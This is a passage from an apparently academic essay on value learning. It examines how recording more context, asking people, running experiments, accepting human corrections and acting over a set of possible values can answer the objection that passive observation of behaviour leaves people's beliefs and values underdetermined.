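The most obvious reply to the objection is to challenge its first premise by recording more context, so that less is missing. There is some evidence that this helps. In the intensive-care data that Benac and colleagues studied, including all the clinical variables cut their measure of missing information by more than half.

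But extra context can make the inference worse, as with the blood pressure reading that arrived after the doctors had decided. A learner that doesn't know the café's opening hours correctly infers that the person going there wanted a drink, but adding the hours to the record could lead it to the wrong answer.

Asking people what they knew also challenges the first premise. It would solve the café case, and Manski's work shows how people's stated probabilities can be used to separate their expectations from their preferences. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) provides more evidence that actions alone can leave beliefs unclear. It used over 1.5 million behaviour sequences from language-model agents with 36 profiles. Classifiers identified what the agents were pursuing 98 to 100% of the time, but identified their belief systems, meaning how they interpreted their goals, at most 34% of the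 time. These percentages may not carry over to people because the agents were artificial.

But people can't always give the right answer. Someone who took the wrong pill, for example, doesn't know it.

### Changing the situation

Experiments can challenge the second premise by creating situations in which rival explanations predict different actions. If the person is told that the café is closed and stays at home, they probably wanted a drink. If they go anyway, they probably wanted the walk. Similarly, offering the student a shortcut to the qualification would test whether they enjoy the boring work.

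*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) recovers people's social preferences from their choices in economic games, with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. This shows choices can be very informative when researchers design the situation and control what the players are told. Even then, some beliefs may stay hidden, such as what the proposer in Manski's ultimatum game expects the other player to accept.

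Natural experiments can help where researchers can't run their own. Rambachan, for example, used the rotating court calendar to compare similar groups of defendants. But such comparisons cover only particular decisions, and nobody can randomise whom people marry or whether they have children. So experiments seem likely to clarify many everyday preferences but leave some of the most important ones uncertain.

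### Filling the gap with general knowledge

A language model might already know what people in a given situation usually know. It could guess that someone who goes to a closed café hasn't checked the hours, or that someone who studies every day has an exam coming. The record would still omit these facts, but the omission would do less harm, so this reply weakens the first premise without removing it.

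There is only indirect evidence that a rough guess about what people knew would help in inferring their values. Evans and colleagues' model could infer preferences and beliefs together because the researchers gave it plausible starting probabilities, and a language model might supply these for many more situations. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality badly harms inference. But in many cases, a model that assumed the right kind did much better than the standard logit model, even when it got the strength of the irrationality wrong. A rough guess about what people knew might be similarly useful, though that study examined biases and not missing facts.

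General knowledge is least useful for information specific to one case. A model may know that doctors often look at a patient's skin colour, but not what this patient looked like. It may also have learned from authors who didn't write down what they knew. If it guesses wrongly, training on the same record of actions may never correct it, so general knowledge works best combined with questions or experiments.

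### Letting people correct the system

A system that acts, asks and accepts corrections gets information that no passive record contains. This challenges the second premise, because the system can now observe the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose an assistant concludes from 99 days of data that a student enjoys boring tasks, and offers to find more. The student's refusal would be better evidence than another 99 days of data on their studying.

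Steinhardt and Evans note that active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask or observe, can help when several rewards could explain the behaviour. Querying the demonstrator also helped in Swamy's simulations, but made little difference in TunnelVision, where the demonstrator never needed to look around.

People may have the same blind spot. They correct the errors they notice and may not mention what seems obvious to them. The reasons for a correction can also be hidden, so the system should sometimes ask why. None of this helps if the first mistake is irreversible. Russell's emphasis on uncertainty matters here because a system that is sure of its conclusions has little reason to ask before acting.

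### Acting on a set of possible values

The last reply is that the learner doesn't need a single answer, even if all three premises are true. The learner can keep every set of values consistent with the evidence and look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. In the café case, telling the person about the opening hours is useful if they want a drink and does almost no harm if they want a walk. Warning that the drug doesn't work is similarly safe under all three explanations.

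Gualdani and Sinha's bounds for voters show that such sets can be informative in some respects and very wide in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what a competent AI system would choose in a new situation. In its example, a medical AI that has been observed choosing between two treatments must now choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. On a scale where outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Its past behaviour rules out the most extreme possibilities but doesn't settle which treatment it would choose. Even this range requires data on outcomes and the assumption that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original setting.

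Skalse and Abate also suggest methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward, including some that penalise side effects. These methods can prevent harm, but they don't help the system learn what people want, and they may leave it with too little to act on. Ruan and colleagues prove that in some settings no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator. A cautious system may then have to ask someone or leave things as they are.

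### Passive observation and value learning

Hidden information defeats passive observation as a general method for learning human values. When two explanations predict the same recorded actions, choosing between them requires an added assumption or another kind of evidence. Questions, experiments and corrections can supply that evidence, so value learning is still possible. The objection also doesn't refute Russell's proposal as a whole, if "behaviour" includes how people answer questions and respond to a machine's mistakes.

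Even a complete record might not be enough to learn someone's values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably help him quit. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his actions correctly in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. But he may not value it, since he may be addicted or in denial about the risks. They argue that standard IRL wouldn't find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen situations.

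Even a learner that knew everything Bob knew would still have to decide which of his choices reflect what he values. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. Bob, for example, might choose differently after a month without cigarettes. But someone has to decide which conditions count as good reflection, and Steinhardt and Evans say that turning such ideas into practical and safe algorithms remains difficult.
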